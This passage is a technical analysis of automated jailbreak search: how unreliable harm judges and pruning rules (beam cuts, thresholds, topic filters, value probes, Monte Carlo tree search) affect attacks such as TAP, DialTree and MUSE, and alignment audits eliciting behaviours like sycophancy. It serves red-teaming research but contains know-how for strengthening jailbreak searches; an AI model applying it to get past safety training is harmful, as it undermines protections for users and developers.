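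Schwinn and colleagues' main comparison used 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for each pair of attack and model, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful replies, was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of the time on Gemma-27B's. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised the average accuracy across evaluators to 70%. The paper reports the average for all requests as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

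Moving the pass mark wouldn't solve the problem, because a score cut relies on harmful replies tending to score higher than harmless ones. The area under the ROC curve measures this as the probability that an evaluator scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For an evaluator called JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, the other optimised attack. Averaging the scores of several evaluators didn't help much, and on some requests the evaluators agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

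Schwinn and colleagues also corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. In the example they highlight, Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest because false positives accumulate over its long searches. *Escaping Alignment* found a similar problem on its 20 hardest prompts, where almost all of the reported jailbreaks were false. These false positives made up about 1.4% of the replies, and at that rate a search will more likely than not stop on one within 50 replies.

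The comparison with a coin flip applies only to the replies in the audit. StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most of a typical search, so overall accuracy in a search should be much higher. The audit also provides little evidence about false negatives, which cause false discards, because nobody labelled the low-scoring replies that a score cut would remove.

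*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its own combination of evaluators, the best-balanced of those it tested, judged 16.4% of hazardous replies safe and 37.9% of safe replies hazardous. Trained human annotators also found encoded, narrative and other unusual formats hard to judge, so some of the measured error may come from mistakes in the human labels.

### How often evaluators miss real jailbreaks

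Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the verdicts of four evaluators with the majority vote of three people on 596 replies, about 270 of them harmful. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful replies that the evaluator flags, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses.

| Evaluator | Type | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
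| HarmBench classifier | Trained classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Chat model | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat model | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Chat model | 88.9% | 5.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B was usually right when it flagged a reply, but it missed about 223 of the 270 harmful ones. The comparison probably makes the classifier look better than it is, because the replies came from the set its developers had used to validate it. The chat models were also small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a larger model with better instructions might miss far fewer. Changes that left the harmful content intact affected the chat models' verdicts much more than the classifier's.

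*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing evaluators on 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals. It counted only complete answers to the original request as successes, and there were 73. Recall ranged from 0% to 98.6%. An evaluator based on Llama Guard found none of the 73 but had an accuracy of 77.9%, because it called every reply a failure and was right about 257 of the 330. JailbreakRadar found 72 of the 73, but fewer than a quarter of the replies it flagged were successes.

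The model that applies the scoring instructions can matter as much as the instructions themselves. When Huang and colleagues used StrongREJECT's instructions with GPT-4o mini, recall was 25.7%. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used the same instructions on the same 330 replies, but with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model altered so that it seldom refuses. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.0%, so recall must have been at least 74%.

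Mu also found that good evaluators can do much better than chance. JADES, the best of the six tested, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. It agreed with human labels on 95.2% of those 330 replies and 92.3% of another 400, which did include refusals.

The HarmBench classifier appears in all four studies, and its accuracy depends heavily on which replies it has to judge.

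| Replies | Study | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 596 from its own validation set | Gao | 90.1% |
| 400, including refusals | Mu | 88.3% |
| 330, without refusals | Huang and colleagues | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered requests, preselected by StrongREJECT | Schwinn and colleagues | As low as 45% |

The most useful measurement of false negatives for recent large models comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's full report on the tests mentioned earlier. Members of the red team labeled 600 replies. The automated evaluator ran three checks with GPT-5.4-mini and reported a success only if the reply passed all three. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed replies as successes and missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks, with miss rates ranging from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. Requiring three passes keeps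 false alarms rare but makes misses more common.

The miss rate could be higher in ordinary use, because most searches produce far more rejections than passes. For 400 of the 600 replies, Timm and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers that the evaluator had passed and rejected. The published rates imply that it missed about 58 jailbreaks, presumably nearly all among those 200 or so rejected replies. If the evaluator rejected four replies in five, with the same error rates among passed and rejected replies, it would miss more than half of the true jailbreaks.

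Misses like these can decide which attacks survive. FAR.AI tested each jailbreak technique on a small sample of goals and dropped it if the evaluator passed fewer than half of the replies. To count as universal in the end, a technique had to pass on at least 75% of a domain's goals. If the misses were spread evenly, it would have to truly work on about 98% of the goals to reach that mark. In biology, a technique that worked on every goal would average only 67% and usually fall short. (The biology estimate is rough: a preliminary count of 21 misses in 61 has a 95% interval from 24% to 47%.)

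Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have produced more jailbreaks than they counted, though they think the comparison between models still holds. They did find ten universal jailbreaks for biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. This may be because the evaluator missed fewer successes for some techniques than for others. If so, its bias would also have affected which techniques survived.

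## How likely a noisy cut is to discard a promising branch

A simple model roughly estimates how often a noisy score cut discards a promising branch. Its figures are calculated, not measured in real searches.

With its published settings and no off-topic filter, TAP makes four revisions of each of its ten survivors and keeps the ten highest-scoring of the 40 candidates. Here, one candidate is promising and the other 39 are ordinary, all with the same true score. Each candidate gets one score, which is its true score plus normally distributed noise. The promising candidate's true score is higher than the others' by one standard deviation of the noise, which would be 2.2 points on the ten-point scale with the noise in the earlier example.

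### One cut and seven cuts

To survive, the promising candidate has to score in the top quarter. The top quarter of a normal distribution starts 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, and the promising candidate's average is 1 standard deviation above it. The candidate therefore survives with a probability of about

Φ(1 − 0.674) = 0.63

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A random cut would keep it 25% of the time. (The cutoff also moves a little by chance from round to round, which lowers 0.63 to about 0.62.)

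A full ten-round search makes seven cuts of this size, after rounds three to nine. The cut after round two is milder because it keeps ten of 16, and a cut after round ten would come too late to matter. If exactly one of the promising candidate's four children is also promising in every round, the branch's survival at each cut depends on that child's single score. Its chance of surviving all seven cuts is 0.63^7, or about 4%.

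Averaging n independent scores divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. Four scores therefore double the gap relative to the noise, and nine triple it.

| Scores averaged per candidate | Survives one cut | Survives seven cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 4% |
| 4 | 91% | 51% |
| 9 | 99% | 93% |

The chance depends only on the ratio of the gap to the noise, so a candidate that is two standard deviations better and is scored once has the same 91% chance as the candidate in the second row.

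The 4% is the chance that a single line survives, not the search's chance of success. A line that needs only two more revisions to produce a jailbreak faces two cuts and survives both 39% of the time. The model also leaves out the possibility that the attacker comes up with a new promising candidate in a later round.

The benefit of averaging depends heavily on the assumption that the ordinary candidates are equally good. Suppose their true scores vary, with a standard deviation equal to that of the noise, and the promising candidate is still one standard deviation above their average. It then survives a cut 52% of the time with one score and 81% with nine. If every round had the same mix, it would survive seven cuts about 1% of the time with one score and 22% with nine, compared with 4% and 93% when the ordinary candidates are equally good. Averaging reduces the noise, but some ordinary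 candidates now have higher true scores than the promising one.

The closest published model comes from mathematical reasoning, where a search builds solutions step by step. A process reward model, trained to score individual steps, decides which partial solutions to keep. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) also assume normally distributed noise. They prove a lower bound on the chance that a cut removes every partial solution that could still reach the right answer. The risks compound over successive steps, as they do in jailbreak search, because the search can't recover a branch once it has dropped it.

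### How many children inherit the promise

The 4% figure also depends on the assumption that only one of a promising branch's four children is promising too. If all four are, the branch has four chances to survive each cut after the first.

Let s be the chance that a promising candidate survives a cut, and let q be the chance that the line of a surviving promising parent eventually dies out. Each of the four children either falls at the next cut, with probability 1 − s, or survives and founds a line that dies out later, with probability sq. The parent's line ends only if this happens to all four, so

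q = (1 − s + sq)^4

With s at 0.63, the solution is q ≈ 0.02. The original candidate must first survive its own cut, which carries nearly all of the risk, so the line's overall chance of surviving is 0.63 × 0.98, or about 61%.

The equation ignores competition among the four siblings for places. Competition reduces the number that survive, but it doesn't make losing all four more likely, because they are all lost only if ten ordinary candidates outscore every one of them. The chance of this is about 2% per cut with or without the simplification.

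In between, each child might inherit the promise with some probability, independently of its siblings.

| Children that inherit the promise | Line survives seven cuts |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly one of four | 4% |
| Each with a 50% chance | 33% |
| Each with a 75% chance | 55% |
| All four | 61% |

Below a threshold of about 40%, a surviving promising parent has on average less than one promising child that survives the next cut, so the line is certain to die out if the search runs long enough.

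How often children inherit their parent's promise therefore matters as much as noise in the scores. Going from one promising child to four raises the branch's chance of survival from 4% to 61%, a larger gain than averaging four scores per candidate would give. How often a jailbreak attacker's revisions keep what was good about the parent has to be measured, and it probably differs between attackers. If the attacker model often drifts off topic, many of a good candidate's children will be unpromising.

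Experiments in mathematics fit this picture. Joo and Klabjan added artificial noise to the scores in a search that kept one candidate in four, the same share as TAP, and ran it on 100 problems. Accuracy fell by 12.7% in relative terms when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and by 16.9% when it had a standard deviation of 3, which they call extreme. These percentages match a drop from 71 solved problems to 62 and 59, but not the noise-free accuracy of 76% that the paper also reports. If each problem had depended on keeping a single line of reasoning, this much noise should have reduced accuracy far more. Most of the problems were probably easy enough for many continuations to lead to the right answer. The same model solved 70.4% of the full benchmark without any search.

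Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, examined searches that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. To find out which partial solutions could still succeed, they completed each one several times and checked the answers. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and problem set, the search had at some step generated at least one valid partial solution and then discarded every valid one. These losses were most common when few candidates were valid, as is the case on harder problems. By analogy, pruning should do the most harm on goals where the target is hardest to jailbreak. However, a jailbreak attacker can rewrite the whole prompt in any round, so it may recover from a bad step more easily than a mathematical search can.

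Scores also tend to be least reliable at the first cut. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that a process reward model's scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. If the gap at the first cut is half a standard deviation of the noise rather than a full one, the promising candidate's chance of surviving that cut falls from 63% to 43%. Even if all four of its children are also promising, the line then survives only about 42% of the time.

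*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) directly measured false discards in language models that gradually refine a whole text instead of adding one word at a time. It used stored attempts to check what a cut at each stage would have removed. Keeping only the top-scoring attempt would have discarded every attempt that later reached a correct answer in 46% of cases if the cut came at the start, and in 20% if it came at the end. Keeping the top four would have lowered this rate to 10% for a cut halfway through and 6% for one at the end.

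TAP slightly protects branches that show promise very early. A promising candidate in round two faces a cut that keeps 10 of 16 candidates, and it survives about 91% of the time. If all of its children are also promising, the line has an 89% chance of lasting. A branch that first shows promise in round five doesn't get this milder first cut.

### Branching factor and width

TAP's score cut uses beam search, where the surviving candidates are called the beam. Once the beam is full, each of its w survivors produces b new candidates, and the search keeps the w best of the resulting w × b. It therefore keeps 1/b of the candidates, whatever the beam's width. If b is four, doubling the width from ten to 20 means keeping 20 of 80 candidates instead of ten of 40, so a promising candidate still has to score in the top quarter.

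| Branching factor | Share kept | Survives one cut | Survives seven cuts, one child inherits | Survives seven cuts, all inherit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 84% | 30% | 81% |
| 3 | 33% | 72% | 10% | 70% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% | 4% | 61% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 44% | 0.3% | 44% |

The table covers only cases where the attacker already has a promising candidate. Writing more revisions makes the attacker more likely to produce one, so a branching factor of 2 isn't necessarily best.

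An off-topic filter also changes the share of candidates that the score cut keeps. If the filter removes half of the revisions, about 20 of the 40 candidates reach the score cut and ten survive, which is the same share as with a branching factor of 2 and no filter. However, a promising candidate has to pass the filter first.

Width affects the earliest cuts. At a width of 20, all 16 candidates in round two survive, so the first cut comes in round three and keeps 20 of 64. Very narrow beams do slightly worse than the figures in the table, because the cutoff depends on only a few scores. At a branching factor of 2 and a width of 3, the defaults in Microsoft's tool, a promising branch has about an 81% chance of surviving one cut instead of 84%.

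After that, a wider beam helps by carrying more promising lines. If doubling the width raises the number of promising candidates from one to two, the chance that at least one line survives seven cuts rises from 4% to 8% when one of a candidate's four children inherits its promise, and from 61% to 85% when all four do. At 4% per line, the search would need 18 promising lines for an even chance of keeping at least one, which would take a width of 180 if one place in ten held a promising candidate.

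In Joo and Klabjan's model, which holds the total number of candidates fixed, a wider beam makes each cut safer. A search that keeps w candidates can tolerate w − 1 bad candidates outscoring the good one before it loses it. Because the total is fixed, a wider beam also has a smaller branching factor and keeps a larger share of the candidates. If the branching factor stays the same instead, the number of bad candidates that might get a lucky score grows along with the number of candidates kept.

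Yu and colleagues tested this second case by widening the beam while always keeping one candidate in eight. On the MATH competition problems, search did better than independent attempts at a width of 1. At a width of 32, search guided by a model that predicts the final outcome solved about 20 percentage points fewer problems than 32 independent attempts. Each added independent attempt helps because nothing removes it before it finishes. The branches in a beam compete for places, and many share the same early steps.

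A wider beam can leave many errors in place even when the scores have no noise. Machine translation systems build a sentence word by word, and they score each partial translation with a probability that the model calculates exactly. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) developed an exact search that finds the model's highest-scoring translation, and used it to count how often beam search misses that translation. Beam search missed it for 73.6% of sentences when keeping one candidate, 57.7% when keeping ten, and 53.6% when keeping 100. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) found a similar plateau for German-to-English translation, with errors remaining around 20% even for very large beams.

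These errors arise because a partial translation with a low score may have a high-scoring ending. A jailbreak search has the same problem if a prompt that the target refuses outright would work after one more revision. The model above omits this problem because it assumes that promising candidates have higher true scores, and averaging scores would not fix it. The translation figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect, though, because the highest-scoring translation was empty for 51.8% of sentences, and missing it often produced a better translation.

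### Errors that several branches share

The discussion so far has treated each candidate's error as independent. But an evaluator may misjudge similar replies in similar ways, and when siblings share an error, having several of them gives much less protection against losing a promising branch.

With independent errors, a cut removes all four promising siblings about 2% of the time. This rises to about 11% if the four share half of the error variance, and to 37% if they share all of it, since they are then either all kept or all removed. In that last case, the line's overall chance of surviving drops from 61% to about 39%. If the whole line shares one error, redrawn each round, the chance returns to 4% because having more children no longer helps.

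Errors may also persist from one round to the next. If the evaluator undervalues a branch every time, the search will probably discard it early. A branch that the evaluator judges more favourably has a better than 63% chance of passing the second cut once it has passed the first. Multiplying the same probability seven times can therefore exaggerate the risk of losing a promising branch. But rivals that the evaluator overrates also persist, which raises the cutoff.

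Shared or systematic errors may also explain how pruning can do worse than chance. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use almost the same model as above, with one good candidate among n and normal noise, but they consider when the top scorer is likely to be the good one. They derive a maximum useful number of candidates,

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

where Δ is the gap and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. When the two are equal, this gives fewer than three candidates, and they predict that search beyond the limit will degrade performance.

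Independent noise alone can't make a cut do worse than random selection. For that to happen, the scores must systematically favour bad branches. If one of 40 candidates is good and its expected score is one standard deviation of the noise above the others', it gets the top score about 15% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a random pick. More noise lowers that chance toward 2.5%, but not below it.

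Dalal and colleagues' experiments leave open whether this happened. When they scored partial solutions by how predictable the model found its own text, widening the beam from one to four lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. Both drops are within about 1.5 standard errors of zero if the results are independent. With a process reward model as the scorer, the same change raised accuracy by 6.2 and 8.9 points. Dalal and colleagues also suggest using the difference between the top two scores as a warning sign, which a jailbreak search could log with little compute. With the weaker scorer, the difference was below 0.1 in 44% of the 2,770 selections they examined for one model and subject.

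### How survivors lose variety

Repeated cuts also reduce the number of different ideas in the beam, even if the scores contain no information. This happens in TAP when candidates tie and the search breaks the ties at random.

Any two of the ten survivors of such a cut share a parent with probability 3/39, or about 8%, because each candidate had three siblings among the 39 others. *Effect of selection on ancestry* (Brunet, Derrida and colleagues, 2007) gives the general formula for populations without selection. Two lines stay separate through seven cuts with probability (36/39)^7, or 57%, so about 43% of pairs descend from a single candidate among the ten that started. On average, the ten survivors of the seventh cut come from only about three of those ten.

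Informative scores can speed this up, because a promising line takes places from the others. Suppose a promising line has survived its first cut with one of the ten places, and all four children are just as promising. On average, the line holds two or three places after the second cut, about five after the third, and about nine after the fifth. By then, an ordinary candidate's chance of surviving has fallen from 25% to about 5%, and a new branch that is just as promising has a 26% chance instead of 63%.

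The search should let the leading line fill the beam if that line really does lead to a jailbreak. But the same arithmetic applies to a line that the evaluator consistently overrates by one standard deviation. That line has a 63% chance of surviving its first cut and can then fill most of the beam within four more. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the same kind of early takeover in mathematical reasoning, where overconfident early scores cause a search to lose variety.

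Widening the beam delays the takeover less than proportionally. Brunet and colleagues studied populations in which each member has a fixed number of offspring, each offspring's score is its parent's plus a random change, and only the highest scorers survive. If survival is random, the time back to a common ancestor grows in proportion to population size. With selection, their theory and simulations suggest that it grows only as the cube of the logarithm of population size. Going from 1,000 members to 10,000 would make that time ten times as long under random survival but only about 2.4 times as long under selection. A beam of ten is too small for the selection formula to predict the number of rounds reliably.

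Researchers in other fields have observed this loss of variety for years. *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) describes ordinary beam search as wasting computation on many highly similar outputs. *FutureWorlds* (2026) measured the similarity in a model that predicts what a robot's camera will see next. Across 16 inputs, the four predictions that ordinary beam search kept differed from one another in only 0.28% of their tokens, the small units that make up the model's output. Penalising similarity raised this to 30.32%, though the predictions scored slightly worse on average.

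Similar survivors are a problem for a jailbreak search because they tend to fail together and make the beam more vulnerable to the evaluator's mistakes. Joo and Klabjan show that if similar branches have similar errors, the largest possible total error grows in proportion to the number of survivors when they are near-copies, but only with the square root of that number when they are unrelated. For ten survivors, the factor is 10 for near-copies and about 3.2 for unrelated branches.

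In the study of diffusion models, pruning by score discarded correct answers that plain repetition would have kept. Eight independent attempts at a problem gave an average of 4.31 different answers, and at least one was correct on 81% of problems. With pruning, the average fell to 1.75 different answers, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer fell to 67%.

*SPLICE* (2026), which presents a method for improving prompts, points out that two survivors with different parents may still share a recent ancestor. Checking only the last round can miss this, so an evaluator who wants to know how many separate ideas a search was still exploring should record each survivor's whole line of descent.

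## Other selection rules and a controlled comparison with random pruning

The model in the previous section did not account for branches that score low at first but would succeed later. Multi-turn jailbreaks can easily produce such branches. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MT-JailBench* that early turns may only build context for later ones, without drawing any harmful content.

DialTree, the trained attacker from *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, drew a fully harmful reply in 26.1% of dialogues at the first turn and in 60% at the fourth, after which the rate levelled off. So at least 34% of all dialogues had a fully harmful reply at turn four but not at turn one, and pruning after the first turn based only on whether the reply was fully harmful would have counted them as failures.

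### Scoring a branch by what comes later

A value estimate ranks a branch by the scores it will probably lead to, instead of by its latest score alone. Jao and Lampinen define the value of a conversation s as

V(s) = r(s) + γ · E[V(s′)]

where r(s) is the judge's score for the latest reply, from 0 to 1, s′ is the conversation one turn later, and E is the average over the turns that might come next. The discount γ makes distant scores count for less, and Jao and Lampinen set it to 0.9. The calculation starts at the last turn, where the value is just the score, and works backwards.

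Suppose branch A would score 0.3 on each of three turns and branch B would score 0, 0.2 and 0.9. After the first turn, A leads by 0.3 to 0, so selecting by present score would keep A. The value of A is 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.81, and the value of B is 0 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.91, so selecting by estimated value would keep B.

The formula adds up scores, though, and a jailbreak search needs only one high score. A branch that would score 0.5 on all three turns has a value of 1.36 and would outrank B, even though only B comes close to success. Jao and Lampinen also test a version that replaces the average over next turns with the best next turn:

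V(s) = r(s) + γ · max V(s′)

This suits a search that can try several continuations and keep the best, but it still adds up the scores along the way.

### The Value Probes experiment

Jao and Lampinen's experiment is the closest published test of whether pruning by score beats pruning at random, because one version of their search chose at random which candidates to keep. Their notation differs from that of Mehrotra and colleagues, including in what b stands for.

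| Quantity | Value Probes | TAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors of each cut | b = 4 | w = 10 |
| New candidates per survivor | k = 2 | b = 4 |
| Turns or rounds | T = 12 | d = 10 |
| Share kept at a full cut | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The targets were three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the attacker, which the paper calls the auditor, and tried to elicit 18 behaviours, such as sycophancy and disregard for animal welfare. Afterwards, Sonnet 4.6 scored every target reply for the behaviour (96 replies in each tree search), and the highest score was the audit's result. Jao and Lampinen ran ten audits for each combination of behaviour, model size and method, for a total of 2,700 in the main comparison.

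Jao and Lampinen compared five methods. The baseline was Petri, a widely used auditing tool in which the auditor decides whether to continue a conversation or roll it back. They counted each Petri audit only up to the point where it had used as many auditor and target tokens as the matching tree search. The other four methods ran the same tree search and differed only in how they chose which four of eight candidates to keep. One chose at random, one used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge, and two used value probes.

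A value probe is a linear formula that predicts V from the target's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Jao and Lampinen averaged the activations of one layer over the latest exchange and fitted the formula to values calculated from earlier audits. They trained two versions of the probe for each behaviour and model size, one for the average next turn and one for the best next turn.

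| Method | Peak score, 4B | Peak score, 12B | Peak score, 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tree search, random survivors | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Tree search, probe for the average next turn | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Tree search, probe for the best next turn | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tree search, Opus 4.8 judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Random selection beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and by 0.15 on each of the others, with 95% intervals of about ±0.1. Ranking by probe added 0.06 to 0.10 over random selection, and all six intervals excluded zero. Keeping several conversations going, without ranking them, therefore accounted for 60% to 80% of the probes' lead over Petri.

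Random selection succeeded, so either many lines of conversation led towards each behaviour or the behaviour tended to appear within a few turns. When half the branches are cut at random each time, a single line has a 1 in 2,048 chance of surviving 11 cuts. A behaviour that needed one particular line to survive all 11 would almost always have been lost.

The judge did about as well as the probes, but the token matching doesn't count the judge's 288 calls per audit. The judge was slightly better than the average-turn probe on the smallest model and slightly worse on the largest, where its lead over random selection was only 0.04 ± 0.07. Once trained, a probe adds almost no compute, because the target computes the activations anyway.

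The probes were reasonably accurate. Given one reply that the judge had flagged for the behaviour and one that it hadn't, they ranked the flagged reply higher more than 80% of the time. The one-standard-deviation gap in the earlier model would correspond to 76%. (Ranking two continuations of the same conversation is probably harder than ranking replies from different audits.)

These results show that, with the same auditor and number of target replies, choosing survivors better than at random would have raised the peak score by at least 0.06 to 0.10. The loss from pruning by probe is unknown because no version of the search kept every branch. A full tree with two candidates per reply would need 8,190 target replies over 12 turns, even from a single starting point.

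The experiment also doesn't show that looking ahead helps, because none of its methods ranked branches by the present reply alone, the way TAP does. Jao and Lampinen asked the Opus judge to forecast how strongly the target would show the behaviour in upcoming turns, so all three rankings were some kind of value estimate.

### How far the result carries over to jailbreaks

The 18 behaviours are tendencies that a model may show to some degree, while a jailbreak search tries to elicit content that the target has learned to refuse. If the target refuses firmly, every early branch gets the same low score, so the scores provide less basis for ranking. But if fewer branches lead to success, pruning one of those matters more. The benefit of ranking in jailbreak search could therefore be smaller or larger than in these audits.

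The cuts were also milder than TAP's, so random selection would probably do worse under TAP's settings.

The outcome is the maximum of many judge scores, which tends to be too high when the judge is noisy. If 96 replies all deserved 0.5 and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score would average about 0.75. This affects the four tree searches about equally because they all collect 96 replies, so the comparison between random and ranked selection is safer than the one with Petri. A Petri audit with the same number of tokens may contain more or fewer replies. However, the probes were trained on judge scores, so they may favour branches that the judge overrates. A mean peak score also isn't a success rate, since a mean of 0.8 could come from full success in 80% of audits or from partial success in all of them.

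Finally, probes need the target's activations, which developers have for their own models but outside testers of commercial models usually don't. A developer can also train a probe before a new model has shown much bad behaviour. Jao and Lampinen took transcripts and scores from audits of the 4-billion-parameter model, ran the transcripts through larger models, and trained probes on the resulting activations. On the 12B and 27B models, these probes came within about 0.01 of probes trained on the models' own audits. On Gemma 4 31B, a model from the next generation, they beat random selection by 0.11.

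### Score thresholds

A threshold drops every branch that scores below a set level, so the number of survivors depends on the target. Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Tempest*, use one in a search over conversations of up to five turns. Their judge scores each reply from 0 (safe) to 10 (fully harmful), and the search discards branches that remain at zero or show very little compliance. It then keeps the branches with the highest total score so far. (The published pseudocode contains only this second step.)

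Both steps work against branches that succeed late. A branch with scores of 0 and 5 has a lower total than one with 3 and 3, although it may be improving faster. The threshold can also end the whole search. If five opening branches each have a 10% chance of drawing a partly harmful reply, all five score zero 59% of the time. A strict threshold then leaves no branch to continue, whereas a fixed-width cut always keeps some.

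The rule needs only one judge call per reply, but Zhou and Arel's results don't isolate its effect. Success against GPT-4 rose from 41% with one active branch to 97% with five, but searching five branches also takes more queries. GOAT, which follows one conversation at a time, is a fairer comparison. Ten attempts with GOAT took 60 queries per goal and succeeded on 87.9% of goals, while the five-branch search averaged 48.2 queries. With a similar number of queries, the tree's advantage was about 9 points, and some of that may come from sharing successful tactics between branches.

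A threshold can also fall over time, so that a weak branch has to wait instead of disappearing. Li, Li and Shao (2026), in *TreeTeaming*, do this in a search for ways to attack models that read both images and text. They test each strategy on 50 queries and refine it further only if its success rate exceeds

max{0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1}

where N is the number of strategies generated so far and 15 is the limit. With six strategies, the bar is 24%. A strategy that truly works 30% of the time will fail to clear it in about 22% of 50-query tests. If it scores exactly 24%, it becomes eligible as soon as a seventh strategy lowers the bar to 21%. Strategies at or below 10% never qualify for refinement, but Li and colleagues still include them in the final evaluation, so a wrong decision costs the improvement that refinement would have brought and not the strategy itself.

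This patience takes a lot of compute. With up to five attempts per query, testing one strategy can take 250 target calls, almost as many as a complete TAP search without its filter. Li and colleagues also varied the starting threshold. With Gemma 3 27B, the success rate was 92.0% at 0.4 and 89.6% at 0.8. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 78.0% at 0.4 and 79.2% at 0.6. Differences this small could easily be chance with 500 test questions, so the exact starting threshold may matter little when the threshold falls over time.

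### Topic filters in dialogue trees

A topic filter evaluates the prompt instead of the target's reply, so it doesn't prune a branch because of a refusal. It can still prune a branch that would have succeeded later. TAP's filter requires each prompt to ask for the same information as the goal, and the opening turns of a conversation that approaches the goal gradually would often fail that test.

DialTree uses a looser filter. A small classifier estimates the probabilities that the attacker's message follows from the goal, contradicts it, or does neither, and the search drops the branch if the probability of contradiction is above 0.1. An indirect opening should usually pass, but a message that has drifted to an unrelated subject might also pass, because it needn't contradict the goal.

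The classifier uses much less compute than a call to a large judge. However, DialTree applies it after the target has replied, so it saves only the compute needed to continue the branch, while TAP's filter also saves the compute for the target's reply.

If more than 32 branches pass the filters in one turn, DialTree keeps 32 at random. With a branching factor of 4 and no other removals, the tree has 64 branches at the third turn, so the random cut removes half of them, then three-quarters at the fourth turn. The developers didn't compare this with a cut by score, but their ablation did test the filters. Without the topic filter, success fell from 71.5% to 61.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 86.5% to 83.0% on Mistral-7B and from 70.5% to 63.5% on Gemma-2-9B. DialTree uses the tree only to train its attacker, and the tests ran without the tree, so the ablation measures how the filter affects what the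 attacker learns. A filter could improve training while discarding some working attacks.

### Tree search with an exploration bonus

Monte Carlo tree search avoids permanent cuts. In each iteration it follows the tree down to a conversation it hasn't fully explored, adds a continuation, plays the dialogue forward to see how it ends, and credits the result to every branch along the path. A common rule for choosing the path is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds for trees. Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, use it to search multi-turn jailbreaks, choosing the next move a in conversation c that has the highest

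UCT(c, a) = Q(c, a)/N(c, a) + λ √(ln N(c) / N(c, a))

Here N(c, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(c) is the number of times it has visited the conversation, and Q(c, a) is the total reward that followed the move. The first term is the average reward so far. The second is an exploration bonus, weighted by the constant λ, which is large for moves the search has rarely tried.

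Suppose λ is 1 and the search has visited a conversation 20 times. Move A has succeeded in six of 15 tries and move B in none of five. A's score is 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 and B's is 0 + 0.77 = 0.77, so the search tries A again. If A keeps succeeding at the same rate, B's score overtakes A's after five more tries, and the search tries B again. A fixed-width cut would have deleted B after the first comparison.

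Postponing a branch instead of cutting it helps only if the search returns to it before the budget runs out. Because B has an average of zero, its further tries come at longer and longer intervals. The theoretical guarantees for rules of this kind are of limited help in short searches.

Yan and colleagues' searches may have been too short for the bonus to matter much. They report the following averages for successful attacks:

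| Target | Success rate | Model calls per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.5% | 5.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5% | 6.00 |
| GPT-4o | 24.0% | 7.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.0% | 12.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.0% | 26.08 |

Their algorithm gets two replies from the target per turn, one to continue the dialogue and one to test whether the target will now answer the original request. A full five-turn dialogue therefore takes ten replies. If the table counts individual replies, the average successful attack on three of the five targets took no more than ten, before the search had much data for choosing between branches. Yan and colleagues' ablation removed types of attacker moves but kept the UCT rule, so it can't show how many attacks the rule saved or missed.

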